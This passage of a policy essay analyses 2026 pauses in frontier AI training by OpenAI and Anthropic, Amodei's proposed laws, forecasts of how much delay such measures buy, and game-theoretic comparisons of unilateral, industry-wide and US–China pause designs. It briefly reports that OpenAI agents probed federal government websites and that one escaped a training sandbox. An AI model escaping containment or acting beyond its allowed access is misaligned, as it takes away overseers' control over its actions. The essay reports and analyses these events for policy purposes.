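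Altman and Musk responded favourably, but President Trump did not. That month Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Trump said that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". But a large lead makes slowing down safer, so it is a strange reason not to do it.

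### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, first in July after the Hugging Face attack became public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company had moved resources from frontier training to safety.

OpenAI announced the second halt in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It later linked the decision to an agent that had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for training. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. This set a condition for resuming, but OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met it, just as the flu researchers judged for themselves when to end their pause in 2013.

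Outsiders could not tell when the second pause ended. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause would therefore have begun around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI did not say until 23 October that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for models in training. A rival that paused in sympathy and waited for OpenAI's announcement would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

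### What Anthropic did in November, and what it asked for

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

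Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause will last until the filters that catch misuse improve. Constantin (2026) added in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

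Anthropic's other new commitment concerns recursive self-improvement. Once the company has trained a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in capabilities research. Amodei called this an experiment. The wait can slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't stop any training run.

Amodei also asked Congress to bind the whole industry, in terms stricter than those Anthropic had set for itself.

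| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new model to improve the next | Waits 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Training | Has delayed one large run by at least six weeks | Power for the government to block training that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Release | Has paused general release of new frontier models | Mandatory testing, and power for the government to block a release |
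| Outside evaluators | Has admitted them | Every frontier company must admit them |

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two further conditions: federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Both would preserve ways to punish a company that broke its word.

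Amodei's announcement left unclear how much Anthropic had stopped. A footnote said that smaller-scale research was continuing and would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that someone inside the company would expose a sham. Nobody outside the company could determine whether the pause was real, although embedded evaluators might be able to.

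### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were not proposing a halt.

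Under one proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure.

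Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The 2015 committee on gene editing left similar gaps. In calling for a common rule, OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, and said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

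### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures a day after the announcement. Its model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI's contributions to research combine to produce better AI. Running the simulation with and without a measure, under many assumptions, gives a range of delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median delays and stresses that they are highly uncertain.

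| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

According to Lifland, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this. The effect is so small mainly because research continues in the meantime, without only the extra speed that the delayed AI model would have provided. If that AI model would have made research 6 percent faster, for example, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

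A wait that applies to every model does more because its effects build up. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's research speed is proportional to the ability of the best model it uses, and that this ability would double every 90 days if the company used each model at once. If it always waits w days, it works with a model that is weaker by a factor of 2^(w/T), where T is the new doubling time. Therefore

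T = 90 × 2^(w/T)

With a 14-day wait, ability doubles about every 99 days, and three doublings take about 28 days longer than before. With a 60-day wait, ability doubles about every 125 days, and three doublings take 106 days longer. In both cases the total delay is nearly twice the wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland's figures come from the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement between the two sets is not independent confirmation. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.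 Otherwise, a company could declare that a new model does not "advance the frontier" and use it immediately.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over a rival and still make almost no difference to when the world first has dangerous AI. Anthropic's delay is therefore more useful as a signal to its rivals than as a way to gain time. One commenter on LessWrong noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so the delay may have set Anthropic back less against OpenAI than it seems.

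### Whether anyone should pause

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He also believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland says this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

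Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take, and a simple calculation makes the difference matter more. As before, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (1 − f) months if the American leaders slow to a fraction f of the followers' speed. The leaders lose 1 − f months of progress in each of those months, so by the time the followers catch up, they are

(1 − f) × L ÷ (1 − f) = L

months behind their original schedule. The result does not depend on f. Whether American companies stop completely or only ease off, the most they can delay the frontier before China overtakes them is the length of their lead. Amodei himself says that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his own figures, then, an American slowdown could just reach the lower end of the "year or two" he hopes for, unless Chinese progress slows too.

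Tighter chip controls could slow China without its consent. If they cut Chinese developers to a fraction v of their present speed, a complete American halt could last L ÷ v months before China caught up, where L is the American lead in months. For a seven-month lead to last through a two-year halt, Chinese developers would have to work at less than 30 percent of their present speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. That is plausible for a company that relies heavily on copying, but less so for one that does most of its own research.

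Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to establish a more durable policy.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects a pause for a different reason. He thinks stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, in which governments would let AI advance faster when institutions could cope and slower when they could not, but he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He expects policymakers to try it anyway, and to pick a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The 2026 proposals support his complaint, since they use "pacing" to mean a delay to one training run, a waiting period, a share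 of computing power or a perplexity score.

Some people oppose any slowdown. Trump believes fears about AI are overblown, and anyone who agrees will think that slowing down delays new medicines and economic growth for nothing in return. Amodei accepts that AI's benefits are enormous, so he disagrees with these opponents mainly about how large the danger is.

Commenters and critics also disagree about whether a careful company should stay in the race. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. This argument assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make everyone else go faster, but Mowshowitz thinks it does. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to set an example on safety also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that the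 safety standards it sets are "woefully inadequate".

### Three designs compared

The table applies the five features to three ways of holding back frontier AI.

| Feature | One company waits alone | The leading American companies slow together | The United States and China agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the pause | Rises every week that rivals continue | Small while all hold back, large for whoever restarts first | A possible military and economic lead |
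| Whether others can see a breach | Only with the company's cooperation | Only with each company's cooperation | Large data centres are visible, but research is not |
| Actors who must hold back | One, but its rivals do not | Three, perhaps ten within a year | Two governments, and later any state with enough chips |
| How it ends | The company decides | On an agreed date, or when Chinese developers catch up | On terms that nobody has yet negotiated |
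| Who can punish a breach | Employees, customers and investors | Almost nobody outside the companies | The other government, mainly by resuming |
| Likely first point of failure | Number of actors | Detection | Punishment |

### One company waiting alone

A company that pauses alone will probably keep its promise for weeks, but not for much longer than its lead over its nearest rival. The first condition to fail is the number of actors, because the company's restraint does not bind anyone else. In the earlier illustration, which uses invented numbers, an actor holds back as long as its loss from a rival's progress stays below 3. If every rival is advancing and that loss grows by 1 a month, the actor can wait three months. If it also concludes that the danger will arrive whatever it does, it is no longer held back by the harm it expects its own act to cause, and it can wait only two months.

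Events in 2026 fit this prediction. Anthropic made its promise to stop depend more on its competitive position. OpenAI's September pause lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's training delay was initially six weeks. A company waiting alone is therefore unlikely to break its promise openly, but it will make promises it can easily keep and loosen any that become too difficult.

This prediction would be wrong if Anthropic held off training its next model until, say, June 2027 while OpenAI and Google released clearly stronger ones. It would also be wrong if OpenAI or Google, without an incident of its own, delayed a large training run because Anthropic had done so, since one company's restraint would then have spread without an agreement. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, but it gave up much less by doing that than it would by delaying training.

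### The leading American companies slowing together

A joint slowdown among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has better precedents. The pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu research probably held because they were short and covered people who knew one another. In both cases, the scientists best able to continue the work had signed on. The three companies could probably keep a similar halt to large training runs for about six months if it were clearly defined and had a fixed end date, and if antitrust obstacles did not stop them from agreeing to it.

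The companies would have to trust each other a good deal for the agreement to hold. With the same invented numbers, each of three companies holds back only if it thinks each of the other two has less than about a 16 percent chance of proceeding. If ten companies could build frontier models, the limit would fall to about 4 percent. xAI and Meta would therefore have to join early.

Detection would probably fail first. A company that had stopped large training runs could keep improving its methods on a smaller scale, put more effort into reinforcement learning, and restart well ahead of where it stopped. A narrow agreement would allow some of this. Rivals would suspect more than they could prove, as they must have when OpenAI took three weeks to confirm that it had resumed. The pause would most likely end in a dispute over what the agreement covered, followed by a general return to full speed.

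Two outcomes would prove this prediction wrong. If the companies kept a joint limit for more than a year and evaluators with full access then found no hidden progress, detection would have been a smaller problem than it seems. If one company openly broke the agreement within a few months, knowing that the others would see it, the decisive weakness would have been the gain from going ahead, and better monitoring would not have saved the agreement.

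### An agreement between the United States and China

The two governments will probably agree first on measures that require little of them, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. In September they already agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting incidents. A limit on training would require far more of them, and it is unlikely before the end of 2027 unless leaders in both countries come to fear losing control of their own AI more than they fear falling behind. If they signed a verified limit before then while either government still dismissed the danger of losing control, this prediction would have been too pessimistic.

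If the United States and China did sign such a limit, it could last longer than a deal among companies, because each government could use its own law to restrain its developers. It would also cover Chinese developers, who would otherwise limit how long a purely American slowdown could last. Satellites, chip records and inspectors would give each side a fair chance of finding a large secret training site. In Gan's example, about a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

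The threat of punishment would probably be the first part of an AI pause to fail, as it was when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. No court or police force could compel the United States or China to keep an agreement, so each country would mainly rely on threatening to start racing again. That threat is weak against a government that has already prepared to race, or that believes a few months' lead would be decisive. The pause would be most at risk during a crisis over something else, as the testing moratorium was during the Berlin crisis.

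The prediction would be wrong if the agreement survived a serious confrontation, for example over Taiwan, when the only penalty available was a return to racing. It would also be wrong if the agreement collapsed because one side discovered a programme that the other had hidden for years. In that case, detection would have failed before punishment was tested. The second outcome is a real possibility because better methods let developers train equally capable models on fewer chips, and a smaller site is easier to hide.

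### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

The commercial gain from breaking a pause is far larger in AI than in the biology cases. Preventive, the best funded of the gene-editing companies, had raised about $30 million. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and its investors expect it to keep producing better models. A biologist who stopped in 1974 lost some months of work, whereas an AI company that stops could lose its customers and its best staff to a competitor. The good record of short pauses among scientists therefore probably overstates the chance that a similar pause among companies would hold.

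Concentration, however, makes a pause on frontier AI easier to enforce. Any of hundreds of fertility clinics could help to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and almost anyone can release a balloon. Frontier AI needs advanced chips that few companies can make, large data centres and scarce experts. A government enforcing a pause would therefore have gatekeepers to work with, which the other two fields lacked. This advantage supports the third design most, since only governments can control the supply of chips across borders. It will shrink if training frontier models takes fewer chips.

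An AI pause is also harder to define than comparisons with gene editing suggest, because it is harder to tell when the pause has been broken. The birth of an edited child is a single event, and scientists agreed at once that it had crossed the line. An AI company can approach a forbidden level of capability through many small improvements, none of which looks like a breach, and use the result internally without releasing anything.

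Finally, the leading AI developers are asking for limits on their own work. In gene editing and geoengineering, those who called for a halt were mostly asking other people to stop. The AI companies look more like Paul Berg or the flu researchers, who asked for a pause in their own work. This similarity makes an assurance game more plausible than a prisoner's dilemma. But Berg's group and the flu researchers stopped before any government required it, and their pauses covered the experiments that worried them most. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused for weeks at a time and want common rules before they give up more. If they mean what they say, they should accept a binding limit that would end their lead, and Congress could test that by offering them one.
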